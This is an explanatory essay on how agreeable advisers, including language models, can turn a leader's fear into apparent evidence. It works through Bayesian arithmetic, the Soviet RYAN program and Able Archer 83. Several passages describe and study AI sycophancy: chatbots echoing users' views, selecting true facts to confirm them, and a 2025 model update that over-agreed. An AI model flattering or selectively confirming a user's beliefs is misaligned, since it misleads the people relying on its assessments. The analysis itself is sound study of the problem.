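# AI advisers that confirm what leaders already fear in a crisis

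## How an adviser can turn a fear into apparent evidence

Leaders in an international crisis depend on advisers to tell them whether an attack is coming. An adviser here means any person, program or language model that gives a decision-maker assessments or options, such as an intelligence officer, an early-warning computer or a chatbot on an aide's laptop. The leader usually has a view before asking. An adviser that has picked up this view may repeat it as an assessment. The leader may then treat the assessment as independent evidence for the original fear, and become more certain of it without having learned anything new about the enemy.

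The problem is older than language models. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence officers collected signs of a Western nuclear strike under a program named RYAN, and in 1979 and 1983 American and Soviet warning systems reported missiles that did not exist. In some of these episodes people found confirmation of what they feared, while in others an officer did not believe the false alarm. Language models add an adviser whose training has made it tend to agree with whoever is using it.

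### What a warning is worth

A prior is how probable someone thinks something is before seeing the next piece of evidence. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a resident who has not yet looked out the window has a prior of 10% for rain.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a report as evidence. It is the probability of the report if the feared event is real, divided by its probability if the event is not real. A wet pavement is strong evidence of rain on a street that nobody washes, but almost no evidence on one that a lorry sprays every morning, because that pavement would be wet either way. Disconfirming evidence is more probable if a belief is false than if it is true, so its ratio is below 1. For someone who fears that a friend is angry, a warm birthday message is disconfirming because a contented friend is more likely to send one, though an angry friend still might.

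Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* applied these ideas to warnings of war. He had been an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, which was testing whether a formula could help its staff. The formula is R = P × L, where R is the revised odds, P is the prior odds and L is the likelihood ratio. If foreign troops move to a border, and the analyst thinks this is twice as likely with war imminent as without, then L is 2 and the odds of war double. In the trials, the analysts judged only L, and a machine updated the odds. An analyst working this way estimates how likely the troop movement would be if war were coming and if it were not, and never has to defend an earlier opinion about the war itself.

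Suppose a leader puts the chance of attack at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. An honest adviser warns of an attack in 90% of cases where one is coming and 10% of cases where none is, so its warning has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the leader's odds by 9 makes them even, so after a warning the leader should put the chance of attack at 50%.

An agreeable adviser that detects the leader's fear says "attack" 90% of the time, whatever the enemy is doing. Its warning is equally likely with or without an attack, so the odds are multiplied by 1 and the leader should stay at 10%. But both advisers use the same word, and a leader who mistakes the agreeable one for the honest one will multiply the odds by 9 and go to 50%. A second warning multiplies the odds by 9 again, and the leader reaches 90% even though neither warning contained any information.

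Most real advisers probably fall somewhere in between. An adviser that answers honestly half the time and echoes the frightened leader the other half would say "attack" in 90% of real attacks and in 50% of cases where no attack is coming. Its warning is therefore 1.8 times as likely when an attack is real, which is enough to raise the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 10% to about 17%.

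Leaders often have reasons for their fears, so a historian looking back over many crises might find that even the agreeable adviser's warnings came more often before real attacks. The correlation would be real, but the warnings would still be useless to the leader, whose prior already includes those reasons. A leader who treats the adviser's agreement as further evidence counts them twice. Honest reports can cause double counting too. Two officers who have read the same intercepted message have one piece of evidence between them, and moving from 50% to 90% requires a second report with its own basis.

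### Why a careful reasoner can miss the echo

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants, making the answer less accurate. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) give the example of a chatbot that is likely to agree whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. They then work out how such agreement affects a user who reasons perfectly.

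A sycophantic source supplies the kind of fact one would expect to see if the user's hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased source draws each new fact from the world. A user who is unaware that the source is sycophantic can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still end up treating their own hypothesis as evidence for itself. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many users, the probability of settling on any given hypothesis is exactly what it was before the conversation, so the group gets no closer to the truth. Each user nevertheless grows more certain of the chosen hypothesis, because the new facts keep fitting it. This happens even without vanity or wishful thinking, as long as the user mistakenly believes the source is impartial.

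Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of this sort. The simulated user starts undecided between two hypotheses, voices an opinion in each round and receives one claim in reply. An impartial chatbot gives a true fact picked at random. A sycophantic one gives whatever claim, true or false, will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion just voiced. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations when every answer was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic answer in ten raised the rate significantly.

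Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies, and both helped only partly. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate, but it could still mislead some users by choosing which truths to tell. Warning users about sycophancy also lowered the rate. Warned users soon stopped trusting a chatbot that flattered most of the time, but one that flattered in 10% to 50% of its answers still did measurable harm. A flattering chatbot limited to true statements misled warned users more effectively than one that could make things up, probably because selection is harder to detect than fabrication. The rates do not carry over to a cabinet room, because the simulated user has no other source, while a leader has embassies, satellites and colleagues who disagree. But an adviser whose citations are all accurate can still mislead a leader by selecting which facts to present.

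Real leaders also have confirmation bias, a tendency to seek, notice and believe what fits an existing belief. The standard demonstration is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People are told that the numbers 2-4-6 obey a hidden rule. They tend to guess "even numbers rising by two" and test the guess with 8-10-12, which also obeys the rule because the rule is only that the numbers rise. Trying 1-2-3 would expose the mistake, but few people test a sequence they expect to break the rule. Batista and Griffiths point out that looking for confirming cases can be an efficient way to search when the thing sought is rare. The strategy fails when the answer to nearly every question is yes.

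### Four routes from a false fear to a decision

Staff may report what their superiors want. McDermott (2026) argues in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that rulers with highly personal power choose advisers for loyalty over competence, and that such advisers rarely challenge even absurd judgments, often because they fear for their jobs or their lives. Staff can mislead a leader without lying. For example, an officer ordered to look for signs of attack can report many true observations that suggest one and omit those that don't.

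A warning computer or one of its inputs, such as a sensor, can fail regardless of what its users fear, just as burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm whether or not the owner is afraid of fire. Beliefs matter afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to trust the warning. Zlotnick observed that an analyst's opinion of a report's accuracy depends on what the analyst already thinks. In 1962, analysts who could not imagine the Soviet Union shipping missiles to Cuba found it hard to believe refugees who described the missiles. A leader who expects an attack may make the opposite error and believe a false report too readily.

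Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user, and it comes largely from training on human judgments of which answers are better. It differs from hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, such as the address of a restaurant that never existed. A sycophantic answer can be entirely true, and a hallucination can contradict the user's view as easily as support it. The worst case is when a model does both by inventing a fact that suits the user.

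Finally, the user may trust the machine too much. Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a driver follows the satnav onto a closed road. It matters wherever officials use a decision-support system, which is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for a decision-maker. The machine's errors can get through even if it isn't biased toward any conclusion.

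When a machine contradicts its user, automation bias would lead the user to defer to it, while confirmation bias would lead the user to dismiss it. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report that workshop participants in a simulated nuclear crisis embraced the AI when it reinforced their views and dismissed it when it did not, though this finding rests on discussion afterwards rather than measurement. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, measured a similar effect in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside them. The experts followed the AI more closely when its figure resembled their own earlier mistake.

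The historical cases show different routes. RYAN mainly shows the role of staff. The missile warnings of 1979 and 1983 began with faulty inputs, and people rejected the warnings. After an update in April 2025, ChatGPT agreed too readily with ordinary users, but none of them had to use its advice to decide about a war. A false AI-assisted report in 2026 of nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship raises the question of how well people check AI output.

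### What a crisis changes

Pogrebna and Paul list the conditions that expose nuclear decisions to bias: minutes to decide, partial or contested data, survival at stake, a chain of command that stifles dissent, and growing dependence on automated systems. These conditions make each of the four routes worse. A junior officer with doubts has no time to argue them with superiors, an operator may have no second sensor to check, and a leader who asks a model again in the same anxious words is likely to get the same answer.

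How haste affects people who use machines is not fully settled. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person, then showed them the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time. Participants changed their decision on 17.7% of trials when they had seen the faces for two seconds, and on 14.8% when they had seen them for ten. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors under time pressure, but this was a weak test because the system made only two errors in each condition. Participants tended to become more confident when the system agreed with them.

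Other experiments on time pressure have produced mixed results. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made people rely more on AI advice and use it less appropriately. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that time pressure did not increase dependence on an aid that was 85% reliable, perhaps because people did the task more accurately without it. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, time pressure increased reliance on the AI overall but, contrary to their expectation, weakened the influence of an AI that matched the expert's own mistake. These experiments, none of which involved decisions about war, suggest that time pressure can make people rely more on AI, but offer little evidence that it makes them favour an AI that agrees with them.

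Evidence also tends to become less informative as a crisis peaks. Zlotnick imagined a large power that has threatened a small neighbour, put its forces on alert and broadcast constant propaganda. By then, the only believable peaceful explanation is that it means to intimidate its neighbour without invading. A power doing that would also move troops to the border, so the troop movement is about equally likely under either explanation, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 1. An adviser that presents it as proof of a coming invasion overstates the evidence when the leader is readiest to believe it.

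The decision also depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If missing a real attack is three times as bad as acting on a false one, acting makes sense once the odds of attack pass 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The leader in the earlier example would wait at 10% and act at 50%, so one empty warning is enough to change the decision. If missing an attack is twenty times as bad, the threshold falls below 5%, and the leader would act at 10% without any warning.

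The same asymmetry can lead advisers to lower their own bar for raising the alarm. Suppose an adviser now warns of 99% of real attacks but also raises the alarm in half of the cases where nothing is coming. Its warning is only about twice as likely when an attack is coming as when none is, so it should raise the leader's estimate from 10% to only 18%. If it reports "no attack", however, that is very strong evidence of safety. In a nuclear crisis, which error is worse is open to dispute, because acting on a false alarm may start the war. Pogrebna and Paul make this point about worst-case thinking, which can be sensible in ordinary risk management but can lead to something irreversible in a nuclear crisis.

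Reassurance isn't a safe default either. Zlotnick gives the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the invasion of South Korea in 1950 as examples of what warning analysis exists to catch, and a leader who feared either would have been right. An adviser that says "no attack" 90% of the time, whatever is happening, also provides no evidence (a factor of 1). A leader who mistook it for the honest adviser would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 10% to about 1% after a single "no attack" answer. The adviser would also be hard to detect because the status quo usually lasts another week. Its forecasts would nearly always come true, and it could build an excellent record before missing an attack.

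## The Soviet RYAN program

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, told its officers abroad that their most important task was to detect a Western nuclear attack before it came. The program was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The West was not preparing an attack, yet officers who doubted the whole idea kept reporting signs of one to their superiors in Moscow, who continued to ask for more.

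The name RYAN, also written VRYAN (the V stands for the Russian word for "surprise"), refers to both a worldwide collection effort and a computer model in Moscow. In the collection effort, officers watched for listed signs of war, and their reports could mislead because people chose what to send. The model compared Soviet with American strength and could mislead because of its designers' assumptions about how strength related to war.

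### Why Andropov wanted it

Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, was head of the KGB when he announced the collection effort at a conference of senior KGB staff in May 1981. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* quotes a secret speech he gave in 1981, in which the "main objective" is "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The order was part of a wider campaign. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces translated files from the Stasi, East Germany's security service, which show that the conference also covered espionage, terrorism and even the construction industry, all under the instruction to "allow no surprises".

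Soviet leaders had reason to worry about a surprise attack. Hitler's invasion had caught the country off guard in June 1941, and a CIA study (1997) lists the memory of that invasion among the influences on RYAN. NATO was also planning to station American Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reports that Soviet planners calculated these missiles would cut the warning of a first strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. They thought the Pershing II had a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its real range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

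Andropov's private view seems to have been milder than the orders he gave. In 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, that the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one, since nobody builds factories and palaces in order to destroy them. He thought they wanted enough superiority to get their way without fighting. "Maybe I am wrong," he added. The orders that later reached officers abroad contained no such doubt, and told them to discover the enemy's "concrete plans and measures" for a surprise attack. An officer reading them would have taken his chief's prior to be a good deal higher than the one Andropov gave Mielke. (Historians still dispute how frightened the leadership was, above all during the NATO exercise of November 1983.)

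### The computer model

Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from the Board. The KGB developed it in the mid-1970s and had it running by 1979, two years before the collection effort began. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be tempted to strike first if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. On that assumption, a program that measured superiority would give warning of war.

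The database held about 40,000 weighted elements covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The software combined the data into a single score, which expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

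The experts believed the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at a score of 60, and 70 gave a desirable margin. If the score fell below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The KGB reported the results every month to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee. Some in the KGB at first expected technical progress to raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. The Board gives no score for earlier years, so the size of the fall is unknown.

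A score like this can fall without anyone planning a war. If the Soviet Union stood at 60 and then stagnated while the American total grew by a third, its score would drop to 45. That would happen whether or not Washington was planning an attack, so the score is very weak evidence about American intentions, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. It is a warning only to someone who already believes that superiority tempts the United States to attack, and none of the 40,000 elements could be used to test that belief.

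It is uncertain how much the score mattered. The Board's report includes a claim that the Soviet Union would strike first within weeks of its score falling below 40, but censors have blacked out the claim's source. The Board found no link between the model and military plans, and called the model's influence on the Politburo unclear. It suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers, which is plausible but a guess.

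The evidence for the model is also thin. The Board had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, yet it qualified many of the details with "reportedly" and had no access to the individual data elements. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, also described a large computer model that gave numbers and weights to the balance of forces, but he placed it in the Defence Ministry. The Stasi's papers from 1984 and 1986 discuss computers but do not mention such a score. This is weak evidence against the model, because the KGB could have kept it from its allies. Some model of this kind very probably existed, but its exact thresholds rest on one report with hidden sources.

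### Cars, blood and museums

The collection effort looked for indicators, observable signs that analysts had listed in advance as pointing to an attack. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) groups them under politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. By 1986 the Stasi had a catalogue of 292 indicators. The KGB's list doesn't estimate how often any of the signs appears in peacetime, and without that estimate nobody can tell how strongly a sighting suggests an attack.

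One indicator is an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House. The car park would probably fill up before a war, but also during budget talks or a crisis in the Middle East. Suppose it is full before 90% of attacks and in 30% of ordinary weeks. Seeing it full then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and should raise a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 10% to 25%. The same list includes officials working late, ministers arriving at odd hours and dignitaries leaving dinners early. Any serious crisis would produce all four signs at once. An analyst who treated them as independent, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 81 and tell the leader that the chance of attack was 90%.

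Blood donation was another indicator. The KGB wanted to know about mass campaigns and appeals on radio and television, which blood services routinely run in peacetime. A more specific entry, blood collection in rural areas near likely military hospital sites, would have been more informative.

The mass slaughter of livestock, with the meat going into long-term storage, is much rarer, but it is still weak evidence of an attack because it is improbable whether or not one is coming. Disease or drought can also force farmers to slaughter their herds, and a government that relied on surprise would be unlikely to start by killing its livestock. Fischer suggests that the sign mirrored how the Soviet side would itself have prepared, and that the whole scheme suited an age when armies needed weeks to mobilise.

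The KGB's indicators also included the closing of the largest museums, "maybe under the pretext of repair work". Because the indicator treated repairs as a possible pretext, an officer who saw scaffolding on a museum closed for ordinary repairs would have no reason to stop worrying.

Other, far better entries included the transfer of nuclear weapons from storage to military units and urgent messages in which NATO commanders ask permission to use them. In peacetime these almost never happen outside exercises, so a confirmed case would be strong evidence if the observer could rule out an exercise. Jones argues that the full catalogue makes RYAN look more rational than the extracts Gordievsky had published did. RYAN's watchers had, for instance, found out about two presidential aircraft equipped to operate during a nuclear war.

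The length of the list was also a problem. If each of the 292 indicators had only a 2% chance of appearing by accident in a given fortnight, about six would appear in an average fortnight of complete peace. A report that listed those six and omitted the other 286 would seem to show a pattern.

### What London sent to Moscow

Andropov set up a special institute to run the effort and, over its protests, gave it until November 1981 to prepare the first orders. Some officers in the field thought the rush had produced badly conceived requirements. In late 1982 formal instructions went to the residencies, the KGB's stations abroad, in the United States. Residencies in Western Europe received a shortened version within a month.

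The best-known order is a February 1983 telegram to the London residency. CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky, the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of* recounts that Gordievsky smuggled it out of the embassy in his pocket. The telegram assigned officers "to uncover NATO preparations for a nuclear missile attack" and listed seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to check blood bank stocks, watch the places where nuclear decisions were made, and monitor the heads of churches and banks. Gordievsky's book reproduces only the first page in Russian, but Schaefer and colleagues point out that KGB annual reports and files from three other Eastern Bloc countries support his account.

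The assignment was worded as if preparations for war were already under way. The London officers had only to look for them, not to judge whether there were any, whereas Zlotnick's analysts had to consider how well each sign fit peace as well as war.

None of the officers in London who worked on political reporting for RYAN believed an attack was close. Two of them told the head of the residency that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought the residency was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy the demand for them. They still forwarded whatever evidence they could find, with an attitude the Board describes as "can do". Moscow sent reminders when reports were late and praised the ones it liked. Passing on a true but trivial item carried little risk, but an officer who held it back would have had a great deal to explain if war had come.

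In March 1984 the head of the KGB's London residency had an officer report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The residency had found the story in a British newspaper, and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. The same month a junior officer sent a second urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles. KGB field reports usually left out their specific sources, so headquarters could not easily tell that the information was public. If the newspaper and the BBC were covering the same events, the two messages gave Moscow the same evidence twice.

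Officers in London also reported a local campaign for blood donors because their list called for such reports. Headquarters singled this report out as especially interesting. It also sent its own interpretations back to London, once describing a NATO paper on better crisis communications as a "significant sign" of preparations for a sudden attack. Officers could learn from such messages which interpretations their superiors preferred. The Board concluded that the leaders' fear produced more reports and the reports increased the fear, which Gordievsky called a vicious circle.

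London may not have been typical, and the system was less complete than it appears from the telegrams. According to the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983), the head of KGB foreign intelligence in October 1983 told his East German colleagues that there had been no central decisions about RYAN yet. The ideas for it filled seven binders, but so far only some residencies had to report every two weeks, and his staff were still arguing about where to put the assessment centre.

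### When nothing happens

RYAN did allow for good news. From February 1983, the residencies had to report every fortnight even if they had found nothing, which the Board says the KGB had never required before. Such reports can be evidence against an attack. Suppose a sign appears before half of all surprise attacks and in one ordinary fortnight in ten. Seeing it multiplies the odds of attack by 5, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 10% should lower it to about 6% on learning that the sign is absent.

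There is little evidence that the KGB used silence in this way. Its London station often failed to send its fortnightly report, and the reports that Moscow is known to have praised described signs that had been found. In the East German files, Fischer found no evidence that either service had given the indicators numerical weights, and no stated threshold at which they would amount to a prediction of war. Without such a rule, the absence of a sign could not lower a total score.

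The KGB also explained away reassuring information. It and the Stasi had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters who supplied detailed knowledge of the alliance's crisis arrangements. These arrangements existed to warn of a Soviet attack in time to organise a defence, roughly what one would expect of an alliance not planning to strike first. The two services decided that the arrangements could also serve an attack. That was true in principle, but it led them to treat some of their best evidence against a planned NATO attack as neutral, or even as a sign of one.

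An appendix to the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) proposes new indicators for the behaviour of Western intelligence services. It counts more activity by the services as a sign of tension, and also less activity by their officers abroad. A third indicator covers efforts to keep up the usual routine when other changes would lead one to expect more activity. Increases and decreases can both be informative, but only if ordinary behaviour counts as a sign of peace, because an observer who becomes more worried in all three cases learns nothing from watching.

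The fear eventually faded. The Board thought the most important reason was probably that the attack Moscow had expected for more than two years never came. When London's acting head of residency raised RYAN with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend replied with "a strong Russian expletive". The apparatus lasted much longer. The KGB created a new division for RYAN in July 1984, with 300 posts set aside for the work across the service, and its chairman still called detecting a nuclear strike the "most important" task that September, as the National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) notes. Fischer takes this growth as proof that Gordievsky was wrong to say RYAN began winding down in mid-1984. Both could be right, since a bureaucracy can expand while the people in it lose interest. The monthly summaries continued until at least April 1989, the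 month covered by the KGB's *About detection of indicators for a sudden nuclear missile attack* (1989).

### Doubts in East Berlin

Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence, wrote in his 1997 memoir that Moscow had become obsessed with the danger of a missile attack and that he found its war games "a burdensome waste of time". He followed the orders anyway. His memoir was published years after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 1984, and documents from the time are more ambiguous.

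The fullest of them is Wolf (1984), *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, a summary of talks with a KGB general named Lev Shapkin. Jones credits Wolf with sensibly warning that computer projects could come to nothing and that someone had to keep checking whether events really amounted to a crisis. In the note, the first warning is Shapkin's, and the second comes from a description of the KGB's new division. Shapkin also warned against being deceived by the number of Western measures that might look like preparations, and noted that about a third of the West's nuclear forces stood permanently ready, so a real attack need not set off every indicator. He wanted to list only signs that an attacker could not avoid giving. The KGB withheld the list from the officers abroad who were to report on it, partly to avoid stock phrases in their reports. People inside the program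 therefore understood several of its faults by the summer of 1984.

The East Germans' recorded objection was different: Mielke wanted the two services to consider other ways a war might begin, particularly a crisis in central Europe that got out of hand. Fischer says the Soviets ignored him. East Berlin also moved slowly for a supposedly absolute priority, perhaps because of doubt or just ordinary bureaucracy. By 1986 the Stasi reported covering 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77%, "though to varying degree". It had still not chosen the key ones, and it had no reliable way to monitor the West's strategic nuclear forces, which would have carried out the attack.

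### The case for keeping watch

The Soviet government would still have been negligent not to watch for signs of an attack. Its forces were vulnerable, and the Board cites American simulations in which a surprise strike left Soviet strategic forces able to deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their planners thought necessary. The United States watched for an attack too. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an article for American intelligence officers, calls warning of a surprise attack "our first national intelligence objective", and the CIA's *Study in Indications Methodology* describes an American list of 123 types of action that a communist country might take if it intended to wage war.

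Systematic monitoring can also calm leaders. Those who rely on rumours and speeches hear mostly about the alarming ones, whereas an office that counts the cars at the White House every week knows what a normal week looks like. The Stasi wrote in 1986 that unusual events can be judged only against a continuously monitored normal situation. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, later mocked RYAN as a stream of regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. But RYAN would have served its purpose if frightened leaders in 1983 had received such reports and believed them.

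### How far a language model is comparable

A language model most closely resembles RYAN when an aide asks it for signs that an attack is coming. The aide may get what Moscow got from London, a list of true items with everything reassuring left out. A model can also repeat a newspaper story without naming its source, so that the story looks like a separate finding.

The causes differ, however. The officers in London privately disagreed with their superiors but had careers to protect, while a model's sycophancy comes largely from its training. Two of those officers complained to their chief, and the KGB could have learned a lot by asking the others what they thought. Each cycle of RYAN's feedback loop also took weeks and involved many people, whereas one worried aide can repeat the loop with a model several times in an evening.

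The VRYAN computer resembles a language model even less. It calculated a score from weighted data, and nothing in the known accounts suggests that the score depended on who was asking. The score was also unwelcome to Soviet leaders, since it showed their country falling behind. It could still strengthen their fear of attack, because the computer's designers had decided in advance that falling behind would make an attack more likely.

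## Able Archer 83 and the dispute over how close it came

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack while KGB officers abroad were under orders to look for signs of one. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed their aircraft and put them on 30-minute readiness. Historians still disagree about whether anyone in Moscow with the power to start a war thought the exercise might be real.

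### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was an annual command post exercise, in which headquarters exchange messages as if at war and few troops move. Staff from Turkey to England practised the procedures for authorising nuclear weapons. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a longer series of manoeuvres involving troops, including thousands brought over from the United States.

The historian Simon Miles summarises the exercise's script in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. In it, proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen grow until the Soviet army invades Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crosses into West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO replies with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities. When these fail to stop the advance, NATO launches an all-out attack.

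By the 1983 exercise, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war, according to a British report of March 1984 reprinted by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records. In earlier years the forces had begun the exercise at General Alert. In 1983, preliminary messages took them there on paper from normal readiness, one stage at a time. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board heard that some American aircraft had also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

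Someone expecting an attack could have read each of these as preparation for war. Soviet planners also knew that an exercise makes good cover, because Moscow had used one to move troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. In the Warsaw Pact's own war games, NATO always launched its attack from a large training exercise.

However, an exercise also weakens signs that would be strong evidence at other times. NATO commanders were certain to request nuclear weapons during Able Archer whether or not an attack was coming, so those requests had a likelihood ratio of about 1. An observer could learn much only from what had changed since earlier years. Suppose NATO revises its procedures before a quarter of ordinary exercises and would revise them before half of those that were cover for an attack. A revision would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise an observer's estimate of the chance of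 attack from 1% to about 2%.

The exercise came at the end of a tense year. In March President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a missile defence program. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study (Fischer, 1997), reports that American forces had been operating close to Soviet territory, partly as psychological warfare. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and later that month a Soviet satellite system falsely reported incoming American missiles. In October a bomb hit the US Marine barracks in Beirut and American troops invaded Grenada. The first Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany within weeks. Andropov, probably the only man who could order a nuclear launch at a moment's notice, was gravely ill.

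### The Soviet alert

The best-documented reaction is an air alert that American intelligence detected from intercepted communications. Perroots, who was head of intelligence for US Air Forces in Europe during the alert, describes it in *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989). By the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had orders to staff their command posts around the clock and arm one squadron in every regiment, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft ready within half an hour to "destroy first-line enemy targets". One squadron asked to leave off its jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading a wartime combination of weapons that it had never loaded before.

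A second American report, dated 2 December, covered the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland. The commander of the Soviet air forces had ordered the alert himself, and it included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The Board adds that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. It also says the Soviets stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. They flew more than 36 of these missions, significantly more than in earlier years. According to the State Department's official history, Foreign Relations of the United States, units from four Warsaw Pact countries had orders to concentrate on the exercise from 1 November.

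The alert was limited. American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation, and the CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots* points out that no other Soviet strategic forces adopted such a posture. Miles reports that some missile bases raised their readiness and held launch drills, but that the officers in the bunkers were told the reason was the 7 November holiday marking the Bolshevik Revolution.

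This evidence doesn't prove why the Soviets acted as they did. They may have feared an attack, or they may have been answering one show of strength with another, as both sides often did during large exercises. Some American analysts thought the Soviets wanted the West to notice their unusual behaviour in these years and soften its policy. The Board answered this well, at least for the alert, by pointing out that many of the orders called for secrecy, which makes little sense for a display.

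### One witness, four books

The claim that the KGB thought war might be starting that week comes from Gordievsky, the double agent in London. He said that Moscow sent a flash telegram on 8 or 9 November (he could not remember which) reporting an alert at American bases. He concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to war might have begun. Nobody has found the telegram, and Miles reports that KGB officers who were serving in Washington do not recall it. Marshal Akhromeyev, deputy head of the General Staff in 1983, later called Gordievsky's stories "self-serving falsifications", but this is weak evidence because a Soviet marshal had little reason to be fair to a defector.

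The story appeared in a 1988 book about defectors, a 1990 history of the KGB, a collection of KGB documents and Gordievsky's 1995 memoir, but all four relied on Gordievsky for it. An officer from another Warsaw Pact service said he had been gathering information on a major NATO exercise at the time, under a year-old order to look for signs of a first strike. His account gives some independent support for the wider search but does not confirm the telegram.

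The air alert is separate evidence from Gordievsky's account, and Perroots insists that Gordievsky knew nothing about it. Miles calls Gordievsky's recollections the bulk of the evidence for a near-war. That is fair for the claim that the KGB expected an attack, but it leaves out the armed aircraft.

### Fear among officers, calm in the Politburo

In 1990, the Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found the depth of the worry hard to gauge. It thought at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. The Board relied almost entirely on American and British files and interviews. Nate Jones, who collected many of the declassified records, went further in a 2016 book, writing that the Soviets feared the exercise might be "an actual planned nuclear attack". Miles points out that all but one of the documents in the book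 are Western.

The National Security Archive has since added evidence from the Soviet side. In February 1984 a colonel wrote in the General Staff's confidential journal that NATO's 1983 exercises were so close to real combat conditions that it was "difficult to catch the difference" between training and preparing for aggression. He was writing for fellow officers, so this was not propaganda for the West. But he was discussing the whole year's exercises, and an army that wants more money and readiness has reason to describe them this way. Fischer believes the Soviet war scare was real but that talk of a march towards war was exaggerated, because the superpowers were not in a crisis likely to lead to full-scale nuclear war.

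Miles relies on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records and on interviews with former officials, and builds on the work of earlier sceptics such as Vojtech Mastny. In September, the East German defence minister briefed his country's leader on the exercise without alarm. An East German military paper described the rehearsed escalation as "a function of the exercise's objectives" rather than NATO's view of the world. The paper's title names a sister exercise, but Miles says it covers both. Czechoslovak military intelligence later devoted little more than a page to Able Archer.

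Rainer Rupp, one of the Stasi's agents at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. This was strong evidence against an attack. If a leader had put the chance of an attack at 10%, and Rupp would have missed the preparations for only one real attack in five, Rupp's report should have lowered that estimate to about 2%.

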